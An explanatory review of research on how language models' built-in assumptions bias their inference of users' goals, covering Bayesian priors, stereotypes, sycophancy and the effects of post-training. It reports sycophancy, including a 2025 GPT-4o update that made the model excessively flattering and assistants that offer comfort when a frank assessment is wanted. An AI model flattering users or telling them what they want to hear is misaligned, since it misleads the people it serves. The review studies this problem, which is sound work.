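# How language models' built-in assumptions bias what they infer people want

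## Goal inference and the assumptions a language model brings to it

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from their words, their choices or known facts about them. Every AI assistant does some of it, because people seldom state their wishes in full. Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that learned to write by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of human writing. The model fills the gaps in a request with assumptions about what people usually want. These assumptions often help, but they can also bias the guess toward the majority, a dominant culture, a group stereotype, the model's own habits or the idea that the user wants approval. A person with unusual wishes may therefore get an answer that suits someone else.

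*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses the request "I'd like the JetBlue flight" to show that a short sentence can fit several different preferences. A traveller says this to a booking assistant after looking over a few flights, and the JetBlue flight is also an expensive one. The traveller may like JetBlue at any price, or may like expensive flights. Perhaps they want that particular departure for a reason they have not mentioned, and named the airline because that was the quickest way to identify the flight. The difference hardly matters for this booking, but it matters when the assistant has to choose a later flight on its own.

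### Priors, evidence and the goals under consideration

An assistant in this position has to rely on a prior, the probability it gives to each possible goal before it has any evidence about this person. The likelihood is how probable the person's words or choices would be if they had a given goal. A traveller who cared mostly about high fares would probably have said "the expensive one", so the words "the JetBlue flight" are some evidence that the traveller prefers JetBlue. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the person's words. If the words are about equally probable under two goals, the assistant has only the prior to choose between them.

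Goal inference takes place within a hypothesis space, the set of goals the system can consider. A goal outside that set gets no probability, however plainly the person hints at it. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that help a human operator, and its method requires the operator's true goal to be among the candidates.

Researchers often describe this situation as an assistance game. A person and a machine act together for the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on, so the machine has to learn it from what the person says and does. In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) present in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both players also know the prior from which the game draws the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same assumption. It is a strong assumption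 because it guarantees that the machine starts with the correct probability for each goal a person might have. An assistant in use has no such guarantee. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the framework to goals written in ordinary language and concede that a trustworthy prior over such goals may not be available.

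### From short lists to open-ended goals

Older systems considered only a small set of possible goals because exact inference has to work through every one. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell anywhere from 150 to 800 English words, and an exact method must simulate the player's plan for each. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier assistance games avoided this problem by having fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its assistant handled more than 10^400 possible goals in Minecraft, though every goal was a structure to build, and the examples came from a dataset of houses.

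Lin and colleagues described each traveller by eight weights covering features of a flight, such as carrier and price. Each weight takes one of five values between −1 and 1, which allows 390,625 different travellers. A flight's worth to a traveller is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights. The researchers paired online workers and gave one of them a randomly drawn set of weights. That worker described the best of three flights in their own words. The other tried to book it, then to choose the best flight from new sets without asking again. The workers produced 2,568 messages over 813 games.

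The system uses two kinds of evidence from a message. The first is which flight the message refers to, from which the system infers the preference weights that would make that flight the best choice. The second is what the message describes directly, since a person who says "the JetBlue flight" has chosen to mention the airline and leave out the price. On new sets of three flights, the combined method picked the traveller's best option 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that used only the flight referred to and 57.8% for one that used only the description.

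Lin and colleagues used a prior that made every combination of weights equally likely. This was exactly right for the experiment, because they had drawn the weights that way, but most actual travellers would rather pay less. They left a "natural prior" that reflects such preferences to future work. The eight weights also cannot represent some preferences, such as wanting to sit with a friend on the same plane.

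Language models seemed to remedy both shortages, because they can name almost any goal a person might have and have learned a good deal about which goals are common. Fu and colleagues argue that designers therefore no longer need to list the goals in advance. When the operator of their robot arm has picked up a sponge, a language model can suggest cleaning the plate as a likely next step, while putting the sponge in the microwave remains possible but unlikely. However, no one has measured the prior behind these suggestions.

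### How the model's assumptions get into the guess

Researchers or programs sometimes ask models to state probabilities directly. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompt models for their three most likely interpretations of a user, each with a probability. This makes the models' assumptions explicit, so anyone can compare them with what users wanted. But models generate these probabilities as text, and they may not match whatever drives the models' ordinary answers. Researchers can instead measure the probability that a model assigns to the wording of a goal, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that this probability often shifts with typos and text length.

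The model may instead propose the candidate goals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model write a small set of possible intentions, then have a language model score how well each fits the conversation. The basic form of their method uses this score in place of the likelihood and has no separate term for how common each intention is. The model's assumptions about what people usually want therefore affect the result largely through the choice of candidates. The method can miss an unusual goal because the model never proposed it.

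Zhi-Xuan and colleagues handle this step more carefully in their block game. Their proposer completes partial words using the frequencies of English, so it may be slow to propose rarer words such as "chump" or "banish". When it does propose a word, the method divides the word's weight by the probability of proposing it, which corrects for the bias toward common words. The correction cannot help with a word that is never proposed. Fu and colleagues use a different safeguard, in which the robot hands back full control if the operator's movements fit none of the proposed goals. This works because the joystick continuously supplies evidence. An assistant given a single typed sentence has far less chance to discover that its list of goals was incomplete.

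In ordinary chat, the model usually answers as if one goal were true, without listing possible goals or giving them probabilities. When someone asks for a good laptop, for example, it recommends a light, mid-priced machine for office work without mentioning that the person might want it for gaming or film editing. Of the three routes, this is the hardest for a user to detect, because a fluent answer gives no sign that other goals were possible. It is also the route on which the model acts on its mistaken inferences. *MindZero* (2026), which covers assistants that must infer a goal while a person is still working, describes how an assistant that settles on a goal too early works toward the wrong one and later has to reverse course.

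### Where the assumptions come from

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and picks up patterns in what people ask for, how others respond and what usually follows. These patterns depend on who wrote the text and how often they wrote, so people who write little, or who write in languages that make up a small share of the training data, influence them less.

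Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and training makes the highly rated kinds more probable. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this procedure gives a model little reason to stay uncertain about a user's goal, because raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a clarifying question or a hedged reply. The model can also learn to assume that everyone wants what raters and users reward. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, which OpenAI attributed partly to an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as *SpecEval* (2025) recounts.

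Developers choose some assumptions deliberately and publish them. Under *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, a model should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and ask when the ambiguity is genuine. A user who asks for "a word that means happy", for instance, may well want several. Unless something suggests otherwise, the model should treat the user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the equivalent document for its own models, classes the question "Is it ok to celebrate Independence Day?" as a request for reassurance and gives a warm yes as the correct reply. Most people who ask the question probably want that reply, but someone who wanted to debate the holiday's history would have to say so.

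### Five ways the guess can lean

Five kinds of skew recur in research on these assumptions:

- Majority skew gives common goals more weight than the evidence about this person, or their true frequency, supports. A traveller has paid extra for a direct flight on every past trip, and the assistant still books the cheap one with a stop.
- Dominant-culture skew treats the customs best represented in the training text as everybody's customs. A user wants a wedding checklist and receives one with a white dress, a best man and a single evening's reception, though nothing in the request pointed to that sort of wedding.
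- Stereotyping puts what people believe about a group in place of evidence about the individual. A 75-year-old programmer asks which of two laptops compiles code faster and gets advice about large icons.
- A model default is what the model itself picks or says when the prompt contains nothing about the user, and it distorts the guess when it displaces the user's own preference. An assistant suggests its usual holiday novel to a reader who has just named five favourites of a quite different kind.
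- A sycophantic reading infers, without sufficient evidence, that the user wants agreement or reassurance. After a quarrel someone asks "did I do something wrong", hoping for a frank assessment, and the assistant offers comfort.

One wrong answer can fit several of these descriptions. If a model books the cheapest seat for a student who wanted a comfortable one, it may be relying on what most travellers choose, on a belief about students, or on a default it would apply to anyone. Telling these causes apart requires comparing the model's choice with the choices of real travellers, with its choice when the word "student" is removed from the request, or with its choice when it has no information.

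It can also be reasonable to fall back on what a group or people in general want. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems that adapt to the individual user, to a persona shared by similar users, or to the preferences of the general public. Adapting to an individual requires enough data about that person, and personas are useful when such data are scarce, as they are for a new user. Relying on the group becomes a mistake when the user has given better evidence and the assistant ignores it.

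### Wrong about people, or wrong about this person

Suppose that 80 of every 100 travellers want the cheapest flight and 20 would pay more for a better one. A model with an estimate of 95 instead of 80 overestimates how many travellers want the cheapest flight. Someone can discover this error by surveying travellers and correct it by changing the number.

A model that estimates that 80 of 100 travellers are bargain hunters may be right about the population, but its guess is still wrong for the other 20. A survey won't help them, because the estimate is already accurate. They need the assistant to use evidence about them as individuals or ask what they want. How the assistant acts on the estimate also matters. If it always books for the most likely goal, it treats everyone as a bargain hunter, and those 20 get the wrong flight every time.

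An assistant could correct a wrong guess about the user's goal by asking, but it may rely on the same prior to decide whether a question is worthwhile. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues estimate the value of a question by sampling possible goals from the assistant's current belief, simulating the user's answer under each, and comparing the expected result with that of acting immediately. If the assistant considers the true goal very unlikely, nearly all the simulated answers will confirm its first guess, and asking will seem like a waste of the user's time.

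## What probability theory says about a wrong starting guess

Bayes' rule is the formula for combining a prior with evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 95% of people want A and 5% want B, the odds are 19 to 1 for A. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be under one goal than under the other. Together with the prior odds, it determines how much evidence a person with unusual wishes must supply before an assistant infers those wishes correctly.

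### How much evidence an unusual person has to supply

Suppose 95% of the people who use a hotel-booking assistant want to stay in the centre and 5% want quiet. Someone who wants quiet picks an out-of-town hotel 75% of the time, and someone who wants the centre picks one 25% of the time. An out-of-town choice is therefore three times as likely from someone who wants quiet. Before any choice, the odds that a person wants the centre are 19 to 1. They drop to 19 to 3 after one out-of-town choice and 19 to 9 after two. After three they are 19 to 27, so the person is now more likely to want quiet.

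An overconfident assistant might start from the square of the true odds, 361 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. It still ranks the two goals correctly, but it takes six choices for B to overtake A, because five choices multiply the odds in B's favor by only 243.

| Out-of-town choices | Probability of B, starting at 19 to 1 | Probability of B, starting at 361 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.8% |
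| 2 | 32.1% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 81.0% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 97.5% | 66.9% |

The table understates how many choices both assistants need, because it assumes that every choice points toward quiet. A person who wants quiet still picks a central hotel one time in four, and each of those choices cancels an out-of-town one. When these choices are included, B takes the lead after six choices on average with the correct prior and after twelve with the squared one.

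### Why average accuracy hides the harm

Before the user has chosen anything, no rule is more accurate than always guessing A, which is right 95% of the time but wrong for every B-user. If the assistant instead guessed B for a random 5% of users, its accuracy would drop to 90.5%. A developer who tunes for average accuracy will therefore end up with an assistant that always guesses A.

Evidence helps B-users a great deal but barely changes average accuracy. After three choices, the assistant with the correct prior switches to B only if all three hotels were out of town, which happens for 42% of B-users and 1.6% of A-users. Its overall accuracy is 95.6%. The overconfident assistant never switches within three choices, so it is wrong about every B-user, but its overall accuracy stays at 95%. The two assistants would look almost identical on a benchmark that measures overall accuracy.

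Log-loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it penalises an assistant more heavily the less probability it gave to the true goal. Before the assistants see any choices, the average log-loss is 0.20 with the correct prior and 0.30 with the squared one, although both assistants make the same guess for everybody. These figures are still averages, so only separate results for B-users would show who is worse off.

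Replacing the prior with even odds would help B-users but hurt everyone else. A single out-of-town choice would then put B ahead, even for the quarter of A-users who pick such a hotel first. Overall accuracy after one choice would be 75%.

### Goals that never reach the list

Both assistants had B on their list of possible goals. If B had been missing, its starting probability would have been zero, and no number of quiet hotels could have raised it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

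This can easily happen when a language model writes the list. If a goal has a 1% chance of coming up on each draw, 20 independent draws will miss it 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). The assistant would need 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including it. Overconfidence makes the problem much worse. If the model squares the goal's odds, the chance of drawing it each time falls to about one in 10,000, and 20 draws will miss it 99.8% of the time.

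Drawing more samples from a model may add little variety. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly gives Valparaíso, Chile, when a user asks for a random city. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of possible next words. Across 14 models, however, the researchers found that a few valid continuations receive most of the probability, while the other valid ones are mixed in with invalid ones. A higher temperature therefore produces nonsense along with rare valid answers. They also proved that these losses can multiply over the length of an answer. If goals behave like other answers, a filter strict enough to exclude nonsense will also remove some unusual goals that real people have.

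Asking for many answers at once works better. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measures how many of the known valid answers to simple questions appear in such lists. GPT-4o covered 48% of them when allowed up to 10 answers, 67% with 20, 93% with 100 and only 94% with 1,000. But nobody has a complete list of what users might want, so a developer can't easily tell how much a model's list leaves out.

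### Proposing goals and filtering them in the block game

The block game of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which an observer guesses the word that someone is spelling with lettered blocks, keeps the proposing and the filtering of goals apart. Their algorithm holds at most a fixed number of candidate words, N, and repeats the following steps after every move:

1. It picks a partial word to complete, normally the stack that the player has just added to. If those letters do not look like part of a word, it checks whether the player was moving blocks to reach one underneath. Failing that, it picks another stack at random, favouring word-like ones.
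2. A simple model of English spelling, which predicts each letter from the few before it, completes the partial word. The algorithm does this N times to get N new candidates.
3. For each new candidate, it simulates how a reasonably efficient player would build that word and computes how probable all the moves so far would be. It multiplies the result by the word's prior probability and divides by the probability of proposing the word.
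4. It updates the older candidates by multiplying their weights by the probability of the latest move.
5. It draws N candidates from the whole collection in proportion to their weights and merges duplicates. Words with low weights usually disappear.

The spelling model proposes words, and the filter combines a prior based on word frequency with a simulation of the player's plans. Suppose the player puts I on top of N and K, and the spelling model proposes "pink". The player then places T on the P. Someone spelling "pink" would have little reason to do that, so the filter sharply lowers the word's weight and drops it.

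The researchers compared the algorithm with 100 people over 16 scenarios. In one, the answer was "chump", but the early moves also fit the more common words "jump" and "hump". Most people did not think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, and a version of the algorithm with two candidates was equally late. An exact method that considered every possible word gave "chump" a substantial probability at the tenth step, despite its low prior. The low prior alone would therefore not have delayed people and the two-candidate version that long. They missed the word because it was not among their candidates.

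The algorithm could still recover because it draws new candidates after every move, and by the end it could guess the word from the stack. Luck also matters when the list of candidates is short. The average probability the algorithm gave the right word was almost the same with two candidates (0.177) as with fifty (0.178), but the standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.05.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had to choose a prior for the words. A prior based on raw word frequencies in written English matched people's guesses poorly, and a much flatter version matched them best. People playing a word game expect rare words more often than they occur in ordinary text. A language model trained on text may likewise overestimate how often people have common goals.

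### Counting the same evidence twice

Word frequency enters the algorithm twice, through the spelling model and through the prior. The division in step 3 cancels the spelling model's effect. Without that division, a word 19 times as common as another would come up about 19 times as often and then receive 19 times the weight each time. The odds would be 361 to 1, the same as for the overconfident hotel assistant.

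The same mistake can happen with a cue about a person. Suppose the hotel assistant gives a 10% probability to the goal of quiet, and the user then mentions working nights. If that remark is four times as probable from someone who wants quiet, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. But if a language model had already read the remark when it supplied the starting guess, its guess of 31% includes the cue, and a program that multiplies the odds by four again gets 16:9, or 64%. The assistant then books a quiet hotel, even though the remark should have left quiet the less likely goal. Counting the cue a third time would give 88%.

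Double counting exaggerates whatever the cue suggests, so it can favour a rare goal as easily as a common one. When the cue is membership of a group, double counting can turn a modest difference between groups into a stereotype. Treating two cues that reveal the same fact as separate evidence has a similar effect. For example, a job title and the jargon that goes with it are largely one piece of evidence, so an assistant that treats them as independent counts the occupation twice.

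*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) avoids the problem by separating the language model's assumptions from the evidence of the user's choices. The model is given a description of the task and, if available, a profile of the user, and it estimates trade-offs such as how much this traveller would pay to save an hour. A separate Bayesian calculation then brings in the user's choices, through the likelihood alone. Ordinary chat has no such separation, because the model processes the profile, the earlier messages and the new request together.

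Separating the evidence doesn't make the prior any less confident. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the model for a plausible range around each trade-off. In tests on Swiss travel choices, they had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from choices as fast as it did with a fixed, broad range. In the simplest bell-curve model, a prior's weight grows with the inverse square of its width, so a range 16 times too narrow would carry as much weight against new evidence as a prior based on 256 times as many observations. The researchers abandoned the model's ranges and used the same broad range for every user.

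### Why post-training may sharpen a prior

Squared odds are a convenient example, but post-training can produce something very similar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the effect to typicality bias, a tendency of the people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. Their argument starts from the base model, the model as it stands after pretraining. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y. If raters reward both real quality and typical wording, then, leaving out a noise term that later cancels:

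reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a new set of probabilities, q(y), that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. This problem has a known solution:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Putting the biased reward into the solution produces an extra factor, exp(α log p(y) / β), which equals p(y) to the power α/β. Combining the powers of p(y) gives:

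q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If the bias is positive, γ is greater than 1. Among equally good answers, the quality term cancels, and training raises the odds between any two of them to the power γ. When α equals β, γ is 2, so odds of 19 to 1 become 361 to 1. This derivation is about answers and applies to goals only in some situations, such as when a request is ambiguous and a rater would accept an answer to either reading. A bias toward typical text then favours the answer that suits the more common goal.

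Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how typical each answer was for two base models. They estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. These values of α can't go directly into the formula for γ, because they come from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

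They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and better answers may be more typical. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets.

Typicality bias cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a 70-billion-parameter model's poems differed in meaning at each stage of training. Most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before the model had learned from any preferences. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after that stage, then to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

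The choice of training examples seems to greatly affect how much diversity a model's answers lose. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. A version that imitated reasoning examples from only two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage and another 4% during DPO. A version with more varied examples lost 38% during imitation and 23% during DPO. Some of this loss is improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives less varied answers. On a programming task, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the drop to a narrower range among correct answers.

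Preference training can also sharpen a prior even when raters have no preference for familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard methods can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude when groups of people disagree. The solution for q(y) shows how. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, the usual model of preferences sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of 4. If β is 0.1 and the base model assigns both answers equal probability, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become odds of 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one, in the trained model.

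*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that a model's output can be either less or more varied than its target data, depending on the model and the dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both errors.

Sharpening also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, whereas post-training appears to change it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict people's responses in hundreds of psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. Their top guesses were also right less often, which would not happen if post-training had only made them more confident. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that base models also predicted people better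 in games of several rounds, but that post-trained models did better in one-round games, where people act more as textbook theory prescribes. Making a post-trained model less confident may therefore not be enough to correct its inferences about people's goals, because it may also rank the goals wrongly.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining: asking the model for several answers with a probability for each. On the poem task, this kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* reports little or no gain over asking for a list. The method is also meant to recover the frequencies in the pretraining text. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, the stated probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large text collection, which may differ from how often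 users have that state in mind.

### When a model's guess is worse than none

A wrong prior can do more damage when it also decides what evidence the assistant will see. An assistant that shows only central hotels never finds out that the user would have picked a quiet one. Researchers study this situation with bandits, programs that repeatedly choose an option, see only the result of that choice and update. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a bandit with two options whose initial data rank them slightly wrongly. A standard method that relies on those data does worse than one that ignores them, although it would have made no mistakes if the data had been right.

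*Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested starting guesses from four language models. Each model answered survey questions in place of people, and a bandit learned from up to 10,000 of these artificial answers before it received real ones. The paper compared this "warm start" with a "cold start" without the artificial answers. The real answers came from three surveys of American adults, about Covid-19 vaccines, immigration and holiday destinations. The bandit's task was to pick the option that each respondent had chosen, and its regret was the number of wrong picks.

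The researchers then reversed a share of the artificial answers at random. With GPT-4o on the vaccine survey, the warm start changed regret as follows, where a negative figure means that it did worse than a cold start:

| Answers reversed | Reduction in regret, 1,000 artificial answers | Reduction in regret, 10,000 artificial answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
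| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

More data strengthened the prior whether it was right or wrong. With 70% of the answers reversed, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 made the harm about four times as large. The break-even point varied. On the immigration survey, GPT-4o's warm start with 10,000 answers had already lost its advantage when 30% were reversed.

Replacing answers with random choices did much less harm, and even at 70% the warm start never did consistently worse than a cold one. Bayley and colleagues treat this as the difference between uninformative mistakes and systematic bias. But part of the difference in harm is arithmetic. With two options, half of the random replacements match the original answer, so replacing 70% reverses only 35%. Reversing half of the answers at random leaves no information in them, so the harm at 50% comes from a bandit that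 gives meaningless data too much weight.

Their mathematical analysis gives a condition under which a warm start should help. Let θ* be the weights that describe how real respondents value each feature of an option, and θ₀ the weights learned from the artificial answers. The matrix A₀ records how much artificial data there is about each feature. The error of the prior is then:

B₀ = √[(θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*)]

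A mistake about a feature counts for more when many artificial answers support it, which is why extra data made a bad prior worse. A cold start sets every weight to zero, so its error is the length of θ*, the vector of true weights. If the warm start's error, B₀, is smaller than that, the warm start has the better guarantee. This condition compares upper limits on regret, so a prior that fails it may still help in practice.

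Some priors increased regret even when no answers were reversed. On the holiday survey, starting from Qwen 3's answers increased regret by 1.4% to 2.5%, depending on how many the bandit used. On the immigration survey, Llama 3.1's answers increased it by 1.4% with the largest set of answers. These effects are small, and the second is well within its margin of error. The ranking of models is more convincing, because in all three surveys, with 10,000 answers, the models with a smaller estimated B₀ reduced regret more.

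The estimate is less useful as a warning, because computing it requires real answers that a new service does not yet have. The researchers also found no single safe value for it. The errors were smallest on the holiday survey, where Qwen did harm, and larger on the vaccine survey, where every model helped. A developer cannot rely on an old test either, because answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months older gave larger improvements on all three surveys.

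Bayley and colleagues add up regret across all respondents, and their bandit learns one set of weights for everyone. A starting guess that lowers total regret can still raise regret for people who want something unusual, as the correct prior of 19 to 1 did for the users who wanted a quiet hotel.

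## Asking models for their starting guess and checking it against people's choices

The hotel calculations began with known odds. Researchers have to find out a language model's odds before they can compare them with people's choices. They can ask the model for numbers, have it score a fixed list of answers, or infer the odds from its answers to many questions.

### Asking for numbers

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked models how much each of a patient's characteristics should count towards a diagnosis. For each characteristic, the model gave a best guess and a standard deviation, which together describe a bell curve. Because the wording of a question can change a model's answer, the researchers asked 100 times, pairing each of ten descriptions of the model's role with each of ten descriptions of the task, and blended the 100 curves into one prior.

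Priors of this kind contain some information, but not much. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had six models estimate 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in their training text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. A model's prior was about as informative as five random samples from the population. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than a five-sample estimate for 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the salary statistics. The models' confidence predicted their accuracy poorly.

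Capstick and colleagues also tested whether the priors a model states match the assumptions behind its direct answers. They had models predict outcomes for made-up cases, then worked out which weights would have produced those predictions. The implied prior was less informative than the stated one. When the researchers added real examples to the prompt, the predictions did not consistently change as Bayes' rule requires. Stated numbers can therefore give a separate program a reasonable starting point, but they may not explain why a chatbot recommended a cheap flight.

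### Working backwards from answer probabilities

In scoring, the researcher offers a fixed set of answers and reads off the probability the model gives each as the next piece of text, so the result does not rely on the model's description of its own assumptions. Labelling the answers A, B and C makes them equally long, so length can't distort the scores. The wording of a question can still favour one answer, so a single question is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

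Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, combine the scores from many prompts. Suppose there are K possible answers and the model behaves as if answer k had the prior probability θ_k. The researchers compare each answer with the last one on a logarithmic scale:

u_k = log(θ_k / θ_K)

They compute the same log-ratios from the model's answer probabilities for each prompt. If y_i stands for the log-ratios from prompt i, and δ_i for the evidence that the prompt contains, then:

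y_i = u + δ_i + noise

This is Bayes' rule for odds again, with logarithms turning the multiplication into addition. Because u is the same for every prompt, one can subtract the evidence from each measurement and average the results. The researchers also start from a mild assumption that all answers are equally likely, so the best estimate is:

u = Σ(y_i − δ_i) / (m + τσ²)

Here m is the number of prompts, σ² is the variance of the noise and τ is the strength of the starting assumption. With enough prompts, the estimate is close to a plain average.

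δ_i is the difficult part because nobody knows how much evidence an ordinary sentence contains. On artificial data, where the researchers set the evidence themselves, the method recovered the true prior, while a plain average of the outputs did not. For real models, they chose prompts that should contain no evidence.

In one test, the researchers showed three small models 200 strings of random letters, told them that each had been produced by a shift cipher, and asked for the shift. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Random letters fit all 26 shifts equally well, so a model without preferences would spread its probability evenly, but none of the three did. Google's two Gemma 3 models favoured a few low shifts, and the larger one gave one shift far more probability than any other. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell suggest that this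 may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to high shifts. The test cannot show whether a model favours a number because of texts about ciphers or because the number is common in general.

The researchers then used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about members of different social groups. They kept only the ambiguous questions, whose text does not give enough information to answer them. For example, a question might describe an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. One answer fits the stereotype, one goes against it, and the correct one is "unknown". The questions covered age, disability, gender identity, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

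BBQ's usual score combines how readily a model guesses with how strongly it prefers the stereotype, and the recovered priors separate the two. The larger Gemma model had similar scores for disability and religion, but its priors differed. On disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and a good deal to each of the other answers. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown", and the remainder leaned towards the stereotype. The smaller Gemma model was often nearly balanced between the stereotype and its opposite, which can look fair on the usual score even though the model was still guessing about people without any basis. In goal inference, a model that leans towards a stereotype needs a better estimate, but one that guesses too readily needs to ask the person what they want.

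Cheng, Griffiths and Snell stress that the recovered prior summarises a model's behaviour and is not an object stored in the model. They do not claim that the model itself applies Bayes' rule. The three models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the BBQ questions are about strangers in a story, so the results are weak evidence of how a current assistant guesses its user's goals.

### From willingness to pay to predicted choices

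Researchers can check a model's prior about what people want against records of what people chose. Arcanjo and colleagues did this with seven datasets covering Swiss intercity travel, everyday trips in London, new cars in the United States and China, electric cars, beer and credit cards. The London data come from real trips and the rest from surveys in which people chose between hypothetical options. Most of the priors came from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

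Their method, Agentic-Priors, puts preferences in terms of money because that gives the model a familiar scale. Suppose the model estimates that a Swiss traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, or half a franc per minute. If each franc of cost lowers an option's value by 1, each minute of travel lowers it by 0.5. A train that is an hour faster and 15 francs dearer is then worth 15 francs more to this traveller. The method divides that amount by the standard deviation of prices in the survey. If this is 100 francs, the faster train's utility, a number for how much the traveller values it, is higher by 0.15. A standard choice model converts utilities into probabilities:

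P(option j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

With only two trains available, a difference of 0.15 gives the faster one a 54% chance of being chosen. The amounts of money in the credit-card data are disguised, so for that data the model rated each feature from −100 to 100 instead.

These coefficients form the centre of a bell-curve prior. When the model's own ranges set the prior's width, before the 16-fold widening, six choices by Swiss travellers lowered the log-loss only from 0.88 to 0.84. With a fixed, broad width, it fell from 0.85 to 0.62. Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers as the width also failed, because the answers varied far less than travellers do.

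The table shows the percentage of the time that each prior predicted the right option before the system received any of a person's choices. Each dataset had 100 test users. The population model learned from the choices of all the other respondents.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with profile | Population model, no profile | Population model, with profile |
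|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer, US | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

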